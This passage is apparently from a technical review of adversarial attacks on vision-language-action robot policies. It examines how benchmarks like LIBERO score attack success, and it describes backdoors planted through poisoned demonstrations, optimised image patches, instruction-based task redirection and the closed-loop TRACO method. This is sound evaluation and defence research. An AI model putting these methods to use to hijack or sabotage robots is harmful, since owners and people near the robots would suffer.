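*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applied extra safety rules to LIBERO runs. All fifteen policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their runs, with no attacker. On LIBERO-Goal, eighteen policies averaged 94.7% success, but only 68.3% of runs were safe. On RoboCasa365, a newer and larger version of RoboCasa, policies collided with fixtures and disturbed objects in some successful runs, and the policy with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine for safety.

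So an attack study that counts collisions also needs the count for ordinary runs, which Wu and colleagues provide. It may need different scenes too, because objects in ordinary LIBERO scenes rarely get in the arm's way. *VLSA* (2025) therefore introduces SafeLIBERO, 32 scenarios in which collisions are a real risk, and scores collision avoidance separately from task success.

A check can also fail to match the task's goal. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for mistakes in the checks of 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They staged each suspected mistake in the simulator and confirmed 61. Forty of the faulty checks accept unfinished work. In one task, the robot has to place a mouse on a stand, but the check passes as soon as the robot sends the command to open its gripper, with the mouse still between its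 fingers 21 centimetres above the stand. The other 21 checks reject finished work, such as a stapler placed on its mat but turned by five degrees.

Song and colleagues then rescored runs of published policies with repaired checks. On a task where the robot has to press a bell, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it. Overall, the repairs changed the results of at most 9.1% of any policy's runs, and the policies kept their ranking. But an attack test compares two success rates for the same policy, and a faulty check can distort either one. The test can miss a successful attack if the check wrongly accepts a run, or count a failed attack as successful if it wrongly rejects one.

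Their audit didn't include LIBERO, but they summarise an earlier manual audit that covered it and several other benchmarks. That audit found 22 bugs, including tasks that a robot can pass without grasping anything.

### Scores near the ceiling

Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Scores on LIBERO have little room left to improve, and the top scores don't require a large model. The table compares OpenVLA and the best results Jiang and colleagues found by June 2026 with two small policies that have no language input. One is the test policy that Jiang and colleagues also ran on RoboCasa, and the other is from *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026).

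| Success rate on LIBERO | Parameters | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 84.7% | 88.4% | 79.2% | 53.7% |
| Best reported, June 2026 | varies | 99.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' small policy | 90 million | 99.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 92.4% |
| Sendai and colleagues' smallest successful policy | 0.54 million | 94.4% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 89.8% |

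Both small policies receive a task number instead of the instruction. Sendai and colleagues swapped the numbers within each suite for a slightly larger version of their policy, and its success rate fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. The policy has stored a set of routines, and the number selects one. On standard LIBERO, an instruction may do little more than select a routine, even for a policy that takes language as input.

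The Long suite is the hardest to pass this way. When Sendai and colleagues shrank the network to 0.24 million parameters, it still succeeded in 95.2% of Spatial runs but only 73.0% of Long runs.

The suite may be hard for models that haven't been trained on its tasks. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on LIBERO-Long, each at three levels of reasoning. The models placed both moka pots in 21 of 180 attempts. They did best at putting cream cheese and butter in a basket, which they completed in 105 of 180 attempts. *CogACT2* reports that X-VLA scores 97.6% on the whole suite.

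### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Two extensions from 2025 tested what happens to these scores when the scenes change. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made 10,030 variants of the 40 tasks. They moved the camera, the arm's starting pose and the objects, reworded the instructions, changed the lighting and the background, and added image noise. These are their results for OpenVLA, for OpenVLA-OFT (a retrained version that also uses a camera on the wrist) and for π0:

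| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |

The wrist camera explains some of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage. A version without it fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved.

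*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5 almost always failed when the objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5 on the Goal suite, where it still succeeded in 38% of runs with moved objects. The paper also describes individual runs that look like replayed routines. When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing normally stands and closed its gripper on nothing. When the instruction was replaced with random letters, the arm carried out the usual task.

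In one of their tests, the policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. An attacker would have the same difficulty as the owner in getting such a policy to perform a new sequence of actions.

The best policies have since improved greatly on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. LIBERO-PRO remains harder, and the best policy in *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026) peaked at 48.7%.

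### How much of this is memorisation

Jiang and colleagues point out that a fall in these scores may reflect poor generalisation rather than memorisation, because both extensions use scenes outside the training data. When they drew new starting states from LIBERO's own generator, success rates changed by less than one percentage point for each of three policies. The policies had therefore learned the small region around the 50 saved starting states rather than memorising the states themselves.

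Moving an object can also make a task impossible. To avoid this, Ide and colleagues moved the target 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. With ten steps per query, X-VLA's score fell from 97.8% in the original scenes to 22.1% at the new placements, while π0.5's fell from 98.2% to 89.5%. This is the best evidence that two policies with nearly the same LIBERO score can have learned very different things.

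Even π0.5 can lose this ability when it is trained further on demonstrations of a single task. In one case reported by Ide and colleagues, its standard score stayed at 100% while its success at the new placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

The evidence on language is more mixed. Fei and colleagues concluded that policies tend to ignore instructions, partly because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction. When they named a different object in the same scene, success dropped to almost zero, and the robot often went for the original object. But Ide and colleagues found that policies did follow instructions on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Given another task's instruction, every policy they tested carried out that task in 76% to 99% of runs and never the original one. The simplest reading is that policies use the instruction when they need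 it to choose between trained tasks, and otherwise can often succeed using the scene alone.

Ide and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus mistakenly adds leftover settings, such as camera numbers, to the end of the instruction in 84.7% of its variants. Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, by 18 to 52 points, depending on the suite. For the other eight policies, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the difference was at most 8.2 points, so the stray text can't explain most of the drops in the table above.

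### Measuring an attack on a fragile policy

OpenVLA, the usual target in attack studies, does badly under almost any change in test conditions. New lighting alone lowers its success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%. If a patch on the table lowered the rate to 4%, the patch would have caused the failures, but the result wouldn't show that optimising it made any difference, because an ordinary picture of the same size might have lowered the rate as much.

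The same problem applies to altered instructions. When Ide and colleagues added two neutral words to the end of LIBERO-Object instructions, one version of SmolVLA lost 76.0 points and the other lost 31.8. When they used random everyday words instead, the scores of six other policies changed by at most 4.5 points on average. Anyone testing an instruction attack on SmolVLA would have to compare it with harmless text of the same length before attributing the damage to the attack.

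A fragile policy is unsafe, since an attacker can stop it with just a lamp, but testing one is a poor way to measure how much a deliberate attack adds to the failure rate. A better test would use a policy such as π0.5, which mostly still works when objects are moved or extra words are added, and would run it with the execution settings its owner would use. Those settings can matter as much as an attack. On LIBERO-Long, X-VLA's success rate fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when Ide and colleagues made it execute five steps per query instead of its usual thirty.

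This problem affects task redirection less, because a disrupted policy is unlikely to complete the attacker's chosen task by accident. On LIBERO-Goal, however, the attacker's task is usually one the policy was already trained to do in the same scene. Success there shows that an attacker can make the robot switch to another trained task, but not that the attacker could make it do something it was never trained to do.

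## Scoring an attack over a whole task, and whether longer tasks expose more

Suppose a tester runs a policy from 100 starting states without an attack, and it completes the task 80 times. The tester then repeats all 100 runs under attack. Of the 80 runs that had succeeded, 30 now fail, and of the 20 that had failed, 5 happen to succeed, which leaves 55 successes. The tester could publish any of three figures as the attack success rate (ASR):

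- 45%, the share of attacked runs that fail
- 25 percentage points, the drop in the success rate from 80% to 55%
- 37.5%, the share of the original 80 successes that turned into failures

*When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of attacks through text and images, uses the raw failure rate. Li and colleagues also use it in AttackVLA for attacks that only disrupt the task. In SABER, Wu and colleagues use the drop instead. The raw failure rate is the easiest to compute because it needs no unattacked runs, but it includes failures that would have happened without the attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own scores and call for better measures.

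The drop leaves out ordinary failures, but the five lucky successes cancel out five of the failures that the attack caused. The share of lost successes has neither fault, but it requires the tester to pair each attacked run with an unattacked one. A study can also report the success rates with and without the attack alongside its ASR, as *BadVLA* (2025) does for a backdoor that disrupts the task, so that readers can calculate the drop themselves.

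### Completing the attacker's task

For task redirection, the tester also has to check what the robot did instead. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that in their OpenVLA tests, 94.6% of attacked runs failed the user's task, 93.2% achieved the attacker's goal, and 91.8% did both, so almost every failure was a redirection.

Other attacks look equally strong if they are scored only by how often the robot fails its task. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GoBA, a backdoor triggered by a physical object, on OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot failed its own task in 94.2% of triggered runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

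The three main redirection studies also define completion differently. Puthumanaillam and colleagues look only at the final state, since many different movements can put a bowl on a plate. Li and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the robot has to reproduce the attacker's chosen action sequence exactly. Huang and colleagues require the robot to grasp, lift and release the object in that order and leave it lying still at the destination. The same run could pass one check and fail another, so the studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

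A tester can also measure how closely the robot followed the path the attacker wanted. *CosmoH2G* (2026), a paper on transferring human hand movements to robot grippers, gives a formula that would suit this purpose:

$$S = 1 - \min\left(\frac{D}{\tau},\ 1\right)$$

$D$ is the average distance between the two paths after dynamic time warping. This method matches points on one path to points on the other in sequence, so a robot isn't penalised for moving slowly. The tolerance $\tau$ is 20% of the table's width. On a table one metre wide, an average gap of 5 centimetres gives a similarity of 0.75, and an average gap of 20 centimetres or more gives 0.

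This score gives partial credit to a run that nearly worked, but it measures only the arm's positions. An arm that traces the whole path with an empty gripper scores 1, while one that reaches the attacker's goal by another route may score 0. Path similarity therefore helps explain why a redirection failed, but it is a poor substitute for checking what happened to the objects.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues measure whether an altered instruction's actions are closer to those for the user's instruction or the attacker's. They save the images from an attacked run, query the policy on each one with all three instructions, and compare the resulting actions, so the measure doesn't depend on a fixed path. In the runs they analysed, the altered instruction's actions stayed closer to the attacker's task for most of the run, particularly where the two tasks required different movements.

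### Which episodes the score covers

For the 91.8% for OpenVLA, Puthumanaillam and colleagues count only episodes in which the policy completes the user's task when given the user's instruction and the attacker's task when given the attacker's instruction. OpenVLA did the first in 76.5% of episodes and the second in 69.4%, so the 91.8% doesn't mean that an attacker could redirect nine out of ten runs.

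They don't report how often both held, but the two rates imply it was between $76.5 + 69.4 - 100 = 45.9\%$ and 69.4%. Multiplying both limits by 0.918 puts successful redirection at roughly 42% to 64% of all episodes.

The uncertainty is much larger for LIBERO-Long. OpenVLA completed the user's task in 53.7% of episodes and the attacker's in 48.1%, so the share in which it completed both could be from 1.8% to 48.1%. The reported ASR of 86.0% for this suite therefore corresponds to between 2% and 41% of all Long episodes.

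The choice of episodes also affects which policy looks more vulnerable:

| | User's task feasible | Attacker's task feasible | ASR on filtered episodes | Share of all episodes redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 42% to 64% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 84% to 89% |

On filtered episodes the two policies differ by about 6 points. Over all episodes, an attacker could redirect π0.5 far more often than the other policy, because π0.5 is much better at carrying out whatever task it attempts. The filtered score is the right one for judging how well an attack works when nothing else would prevent it from succeeding, but someone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs the score over all episodes.

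Filtering doesn't fully rule out ordinary failures either. An episode is counted after one successful run with the original wording, but OpenVLA might fail it after any change to the text. In LIBERO-Plus, harmless rewording reduced OpenVLA's successes by about two thirds, although those changes were larger than the handful of characters that Puthumanaillam and colleagues altered. The 94.6% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of a skilful attack, and the 93.2% that reached the attacker's goal is much stronger.

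### How much of the failure the attack caused

For patches, a tester can separate the causes of failure by running the policy with no patch, with a patch of random content, and with the optimised patch. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with random and optimised patches of the same size and position, each covering 5% of the image. Base OpenVLA succeeded in 54.2% of Long runs without a patch, 24.2% with the random patch and 0.8% with the optimised one.

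If $S_0$, $S_r$ and $S_a$ are the success rates in these three conditions, the raw failure rate under attack splits into three parts:

$$1 - S_a = (1 - S_0) + (S_0 - S_r) + (S_r - S_a)$$

These are the failures without any patch, the extra failures from covering part of the image, and the extra failures from optimising what the patch shows. The table gives each part in percentage points for base OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT:

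| | No patch | Added by covering the image | Added by optimisation | Raw failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Long | 45.8 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 99.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 9.0 | 11.0 | 71.0 | 91.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 6.0 | −1.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

The results on OpenVLA-OFT are much better evidence that the attack works than those on base OpenVLA, even though the raw failure rate is highest on base OpenVLA. On base OpenVLA, optimisation accounts for less than a quarter of the failure rate, and covering part of the image explains over half of the 53.4-point drop from unattacked performance. On OpenVLA-OFT, a random patch does little damage, so nearly all of the drop comes from the patch's optimised content.

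Huang and colleagues placed their trigger object in front of an OpenVLA policy that had no backdoor, and the policy failed 56.0% of its Long runs. Anyone who measured the attack by failure rate alone would have reported 56% success for an attack that didn't exist.

Backdoors need a further comparison because planting one can damage the policy even when the trigger is absent. In Huang and colleagues' tests of GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, the poisoned policy failed 43.4% of Long runs with the trigger in view and 41.8% without it. The trigger added only 1.6 percentage points. The poisoned training did much more harm, since the published failure rate for an unpoisoned OpenVLA-OFT on this suite is 5.5%.

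### Slower and rougher runs

An attack can do harm even if the robot finishes its task. SABER trains separate attackers to make the robot fail, to lengthen its run, and to make it violate physical constraints. Wu and colleagues tested all three on six policies. The table shows the averages by suite, with length in steps and violations per run.

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
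| Success without attack | 95.6% | 97.8% | 100% | 82.2% |
| Success under attack | 86.7% | 88.9% | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| Length without attack | 127 | 149 | 104 | 355 |
| Length under attack | 248 | 210 | 263 | 408 |
| Violations without attack | 601 | 685 | 272 | 913 |
| Violations under attack | 638 | 680 | 704 | 1,269 |

By each measure, the attacks had the largest relative effect on the Goal suite, whose tasks are the shortest. Success fell by 48.9 points on Goal but only 15.5 on Long. Run length increased by a factor of about 2.5 on Goal but only 1.15 on Long.

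The step limit exaggerates the difference between Goal and Long in how much the attack lengthens runs. Long runs already take 355 steps without an attack, so with a limit of 520 they could become at most 1.5 times as long, while Goal runs could become five times as long. (SABER's limit was at least 515 steps, because attacked runs of one policy on Spatial averaged that many.) But the attack also lengthened Goal runs more in absolute terms, adding about 159 steps, compared with 53 for Long runs. A failed run normally continues until the step limit, so unless the tester excludes failures, this measure partly counts task failure a second time.

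The violation counts are harder to interpret. The policies averaged 618 violations per ordinary run, or more than three per step, so most of them can't be separate accidents. A longer run can also accumulate more violations even if no single movement is more dangerous. Dividing the count by run length would correct for this, but the length figures come from runs with a different attacker, so readers can't do it from the published averages.

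A low count doesn't prove that the robot was careful either. Under attack, the InternVLA-M1 policy's violations per run on Spatial fell from 476 to 130. Wu and colleagues suggest that altered instructions sometimes lead to safer behaviour. Or the robot may have touched fewer things because it did less of the task.

The samples are also small. Each policy attempted three held-out tasks per suite, five times each, so a single run changes its suite score by 6.7 points. Across six policies, the attack reduced successes by 44 out of 90 runs on Goal and 14 out of 90 on Long. That gap is too large to be chance variation between runs, but it could depend on which three tasks were in each test set.

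### What task length should do in theory

A simple model shows why longer tasks might help some attackers and hinder others. Suppose a task has $n$ stages and an attack disrupts each one independently with probability $d$. If one disrupted stage makes the whole task fail, the failure rate is $1-(1-d)^n$. An attacker who wants the robot to complete a different task needs every stage to go right. If each stage does so with probability $c$, the attack's success rate is $c^n$, the same formula as for a CALVIN chain.

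| Number of stages | Failure when $d = 20\%$ | Attacker's task completed when $c = 95\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 77% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |

The model leaves out recovery, which can undo a disruption, and it treats all stages as equally difficult. It also applies to ordinary mistakes. If a policy fails each stage 5% of the time without an attacker, its overall failure rate rises from 23% to 40% when the task doubles from five stages to ten. We should therefore expect a higher raw failure rate on a longer suite even if the attack is no more effective there.

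### Disruption on short and long suites

AttackVLA is the main shared benchmark for attacks on VLAs across LIBERO's four suites, and its raw scores seem to support the idea that long tasks are easier to disrupt. One of the models it tests is SpatialVLA, which adds three-dimensional position information to the image. UADA, a patch attack from Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, had an ASR of 16% against SpatialVLA on the Object suite and 82.8% on the Long suite.

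Li and colleagues compute this score as one minus the success rate. Their main results don't include SpatialVLA's success rate before the attack, but *Beyond Which* (2026) lists published rates for the same models. The table shows the UADA scores minus the published failure rates, and the same difference for π0-FAST under the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), another patch attack from the 2024 study.

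| | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA, failure under UADA | 16.0% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 82.8% |
| SpatialVLA, published failure without attack | 10.1% | 11.8% | 21.4% | 44.5% |
| Difference in points | 5.9 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 38.3 |
| π0-FAST, failure under TMA | 14.4% | 26.0% | 15.8% | 42.8% |
| π0-FAST, published failure without attack | 3.2% | 3.6% | 11.4% | 39.8% |
| Difference in points | 11.2 | 22.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

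On SpatialVLA, more than half of the Long score could come from failures that would have happened without the attack, though UADA would still have a much larger effect there than on the short suites. The pattern does not hold on π0-FAST. Of the four suites, Long has TMA's highest raw score but its smallest estimated effect.

The SpatialVLA correction may still overstate the attack's effect, because Li and colleagues' own copy of the policy might have been weaker than the published one. Their backdoored versions of SpatialVLA failed in 77% to 86% of Long runs even without a trigger. If the policy that UADA attacked was equally weak, nearly all of its 82.8% failure rate was ordinary failure. But the backdoor training could itself have caused the weakness, in which case the published rate is the better guide. The effect of UADA on the Long suite could therefore be anything from almost zero to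 about 38 points. Published success rates can also be too low for the copy being tested. Li and colleagues' backdoored versions of OpenVLA succeeded in 77% to 89% of trigger-free Long runs, well above the published 53.7%.

TMA provides firmer evidence on SpatialVLA. It caused 99% of Long runs to fail, so it eliminated almost all successes whatever the original success rate was, while 76.4% of Object runs still succeeded. The Long suite therefore seems easier to disrupt for this policy and attack. The OpenVLA scores can't be used to compare suites because both UADA and TMA reached 100% on every one.

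The patch tests by Wu, Guo and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they include unattacked runs and a random patch on both suites. The optimised patch removed 90% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes on Long and 79% on Goal. This is some evidence that longer tasks are easier to disrupt, but the difference is modest and comes from one type of patch, with 100 episodes per suite.

Other types of attack show the opposite pattern. On filtered episodes, Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that all nine of their policies failed the user's task least often on Long. The average failure rate was 91.6% there and between 94.9% and 95.8% on the other suites. But they were searching for instructions that redirect the robot, and a search aimed only at disruption might have caused more failures.

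Huang and colleagues tested three earlier backdoors on OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, with 1% of the training demonstrations poisoned. In eight of the nine combinations of backdoor and model, the failure rate with the trigger in view was lowest on the Long suite. Ordinary failures should have raised the rate on Long, so the triggers must have been considerably less effective there. Their own, stronger backdoor caused about the same failure rate on all four suites.

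Goal is the suite where policies most need the instruction to choose a task, so an attack on the instruction should do the most damage there. This likely explains SABER's large effect on Goal, and it doesn't involve task length. Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, suggesting that Goal and Long require more planning.

The content of a task also affects other attacks. TabVLA, a backdoor in AttackVLA, forces the gripper open. It scored lower on Goal than on the other suites for OpenVLA and π0-FAST because, according to Li and colleagues, some Goal tasks don't require the robot to release anything.

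These results don't support a general rule that longer tasks are easier to disrupt. Some patch attacks worked better on longer tasks, but most of the other differences between suites come from how often the policy fails without an attack and how much it relies on the input the attacker controls.

### Redirection on short and long suites

The idea that precise control is harder over longer tasks has more support. Li and colleagues' own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, made OpenVLA complete the attacker's action sequence in 100% of triggered runs on the Object suite and 19.2% on the Long suite. They took the attacker's sequences from each suite's own demonstrations, so most of the sequences for Long join two sub-tasks.

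A policy can't carry out the attacker's task reliably if it struggles with tasks of that kind. The table therefore shows, for each suite, how often the backdoored policy completed the attacker's task with the trigger and how often it completed its own task without the trigger.

| Attacker's task / own task | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% / 88.0% | 90.0% / 92.7% | 92.2% / 93.2% | 19.2% / 76.6% |
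| SpatialVLA | 87.8% / 76.0% | 53.3% / 78.0% | 44.4% / 71.0% | 21.0% / 19.0% |
| π0-FAST | 56.7% / 83.0% | 82.2% / 90.0% | 10.0% / 74.0% | 44.0% / 55.0% |

Only OpenVLA shows a clear loss of control on Long that general weakness can't explain. SpatialVLA completed the attacker's Long tasks slightly more often than its own, so the low score of 21.0% mostly reflects a policy that fails at almost everything in that suite. For π0-FAST, the attacker had the most trouble on Goal, where it succeeded in only 10.0% of runs. (Another table in AttackVLA gives 3.3% for what appears to be the same test, and 43.3% instead of 56.7% on Object, so these two figures are uncertain.)

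In the Goal suite, the attacker's control also depended heavily on the type of trigger. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 5.3% of runs when the trigger was only an object in the scene, and in 100% when it was only text in the instruction. This difference fits the policies' reliance on the instruction in that suite.

Even OpenVLA's drop on Long is not due to length alone. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to the variety of the Long tasks and the small number of poisoned examples for each. Their results support this explanation, since the attacker's success on Long rose from 19.2% to 49.4% when they increased the poisoned share of the training data from 4% to 10%, and to 47.0% when they used only the text trigger.

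Puthumanaillam and colleagues found a much smaller but more consistent effect. Redirection was least successful on Long for all nine policies, averaging 88.9%, compared with 93.2% to 94.5% on the other suites. Successful instructions on Long also needed slightly more character changes. These scores cover only episodes in which the policy could complete both tasks, so the policies' general weakness affects the comparison less than in AttackVLA. Puthumanaillam and colleagues note as a limitation that longer tasks with many stages may behave differently.

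*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) tested patches meant to make a diffusion policy copy the actions of a reference run. None was usable on any of the four tasks, and the paper gives accumulated drift from the reference as one reason. Such drift might make an attacker's control fade over a long run, but the paper didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

### Where a redirected run breaks down

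Huang and colleagues went further by recording which stages of the attacker's task the robot completed. The task was to pick up a cup and place it on a plate, in scenes from LIBERO-Spatial. They ran each poisoned policy 500 times with the trigger and checked five stages in order:

1. **Approach:** the gripper comes within 8 centimetres of the cup.
2. **Grasp:** both fingers touch the cup and the gripper has closed far enough.
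3. **Lift:** the cup rises at least 5 centimetres.
4. **Release:** the gripper opens and no longer touches the cup.
5. **Placement:** the cup rests on the plate, almost motionless and within 5.2 centimetres of its centre, for 12 consecutive steps.

With all three backdoors, the robot almost always approached the cup. On OpenVLA-OFT, 49.8% of all GoBA runs then failed between lifting and releasing, and only 7.6% ended in a stable placement. With Huang and colleagues' adapted version of BackdoorVLA, 45.0% of runs failed between release and placement, and 14.8% ended in a stable placement. With their own method, 90.2% of runs reached release and 86.4% reached stable placement.

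A tester who looked only at the start of these runs would have rated the three attacks about equally strong. The results also show that an attack can make the robot start the right movement but fail to make it complete that movement, which supports the view that precise control over many stages is difficult. But GoBA and BackdoorVLA each lost nearly half of all runs in a single transition, whereas the simple model assumes that every stage is equally hard.

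An attack's score also depends on how strict the success check is. The adapted BackdoorVLA released the cup in about 60% of runs, and Huang and colleagues counted only a quarter of those as successful placements. A check that ended the run as soon as the cup touched the plate, without requiring it to stay there, might have given the attack a much higher score.

With a second object, the robot would have to pass the difficult stages twice. If both placements were independent and equally hard, the success rate would fall from 86.4% to about 75% for Huang and colleagues' method, and from 14.8% to about 2% for BackdoorVLA. These lower rates are only projections, because Huang and colleagues recorded stages only on Spatial, where the attacker's task has one object.

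Their Long results don't test the projection either. On that suite the user's task is long, but the attacker's task is still a single pick-and-place, moving a bottle of tomato sauce to a marked area of the table. Their method succeeded less often there, in 68.6% of runs on average over four policies, compared with 80% to 83% on the other suites. The attacker's task had the same five stages on every suite, so extra stages can't explain the drop. A more plausible cause is that the Long suite has more varied scenes, and the attacker had only five poisoned demonstrations to cover them. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to keep the scene and the amount of poisoned data fixed and vary only the number of objects the attacker wants moved.

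## Attacks tuned on recorded images and attacks tuned on live runs

In Huang and colleagues' tests, many redirected runs began correctly but failed at a later stage. Attackers who work through the camera image face a similar problem. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, trace part of it to tuning attacks on recorded images, as attackers usually do. Once the attack changes the robot's path, those images no longer match the camera's view.

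### How a recording goes out of date

Suppose the user tells the robot to "put the bowl on the plate" and the attacker wants the bowl on the stove. The attacker can first run the policy with the instruction "put the bowl on the stove" and save each image with the action the policy chose. The attacker then adjusts a disturbance until the policy, given the user's instruction, outputs the saved actions on the saved images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tunes its patches similarly, using a batch of undisturbed frames and a fixed list of target actions.

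During the attack, the live run never matches the recording perfectly. For example, the gripper might arrive at the bowl two centimetres too far left. The saved action is to close the gripper then, but the robot now has to move right first. If the disturbance reproduces the saved action exactly, the gripper closes on nothing. The disturbance may also not have its intended effect, because the attacker never tuned it on the image the camera is now capturing.

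Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with one scene. Three disturbances tuned on recorded images had lower errors on those images than one tuned on live runs, but all three took the arm further from the intended path and failed. The disturbance tuned on live runs succeeded. This is only one scene, but something similar happens without an attacker. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of a real UR5 arm, a version of OpenVLA with smaller prediction errors was still unstable when it controlled the arm.

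The mismatch matters much less if the attacker only wants the robot to fail. Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned some of their patches on BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots, and tested them in LIBERO on separately trained versions of OpenVLA. The strongest of these patches made every run fail on all four suites, while a patch of random noise raised the average failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. Almost any large error will stop a robot from grasping a bowl, but an attacker who wants to redirect the robot must cause a suitable action in each state it reaches.

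### Targets that follow the robot

TRACO, the method from Ye and colleagues, assumes a white-box attacker and works in rounds. In each round, the attacker runs the policy with the user's instruction and the current disturbance, and saves the states the robot reaches. The attacker then queries the same policy in those states with a clean image and the attacker's instruction, and uses the resulting actions as new targets. For example, if the gripper is two centimetres too far left, the policy will normally respond to the stove instruction by moving right, so the attacker tunes the disturbance to produce that correction. The loop resembles DAgger, except that the policy stays fixed and the disturbance changes.

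Even with correct targets, tuning may not bring the attack closer to success. The average error can fall because the robot gets better at placing objects, while the run still fails because the robot never grasps one. TRACO therefore compares the gripper's path with its path in a successful run of the attacker's task, and looks for the point where the two stop matching. On LIBERO, this means the gripper is more than 4 centimetres from the successful path. Tuning then concentrates on the last matching point.

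It also keeps some weight on the earlier points, because the same disturbance is present at every query and a change that improves the grasp can spoil the reach that made the grasp possible.

### Results on five policies

Ye and colleagues tested TRACO on five LIBERO policies. Four come from StarVLA, an open framework that combines vision-language models with different methods of producing actions. These four are named PI, GR00T, FAST and OFT after the designs they follow, and their scores may not hold for the original models. The fifth is LangForce, whose training encourages it to rely on the instruction.

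Ye and colleagues tested a disturbance of the whole image, which could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a patch covering about 3.5% of the image. For each form of attack, they chose five pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. In one pair, the user asks for the cream cheese to be put in the bowl and the attacker wants the robot to turn on the stove. The researchers tuned one attack per policy and pair on ten "seen" layouts of the scene, then tested it on those and on ten "unseen" ones. They ran each layout five times, so each score covers 250 runs across the five pairs.

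Ye and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot completed the attacker's task, whereas Puthumanaillam and colleagues also required the user's task to fail. Random noise of the same size made the robot complete the attacker's task by accident in only one of 5,000 runs.

The table shows the ASR in percent, first for an attack tuned on recorded runs of the attacker's task and then for TRACO:

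| | Whole image, seen | Whole image, unseen | Patch, seen | Patch, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8 → 89.2 | 45.6 → 79.6 | 56.0 → 69.6 | 54.0 → 67.2 |
| GR00T | 63.2 → 96.4 | 60.0 → 93.6 | 36.0 → 50.8 | 39.6 → 48.0 |
| LangForce | 76.4 → 89.6 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 68.8 → 69.2 | 68.8 → 68.4 |
| FAST | 11.6 → 56.8 | 8.8 → 45.2 | 48.4 → 58.8 | 45.2 → 51.6 |
| OFT | 28.4 → 94.0 | 24.0 → 79.6 | 23.6 → 19.2 | 23.2 → 18.0 |
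| Average | 46.9 → 85.2 | 43.2 → 75.9 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 46.2 → 50.6 |

For whole-image disturbances, tuning the attack on live runs raised the attack success rate (ASR) on every policy and more than tripled it on OFT. With only the recorded-image attack, OFT would have ranked as the second-hardest policy to redirect, even though a better attack succeeds against it in 94% of runs.

The results for patches are much weaker. On seen layouts, the attack's success rate rose by 10 to 15 points against PI, GR00T and FAST, and by only one run in 250 against LangForce. Against OFT, the attack succeeded in 11 fewer runs out of 250, which could be chance.

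Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two forms of attack used mostly different task pairs, so the table isn't a clean comparison. Four of the five patch pairs change which grocery item goes into a basket, while the whole-image pairs include switches to quite different movements. It's also plausible that a small patch can't change the policy's output enough in every state, in which case better targets would help little. A separate test on PI fits this explanation, since enlarging the patch from 5% to 7% of the image made the attack more successful.

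### What the live runs contribute

To separate the two parts of TRACO, Ye and colleagues added them one at a time on PI:

| ASR on PI | Whole image, seen | Whole image, unseen | Patch, seen | Patch, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed images and targets | 43.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| Targets rebuilt each round | 58.4% | 54.8% | 64.8% | 62.4% |
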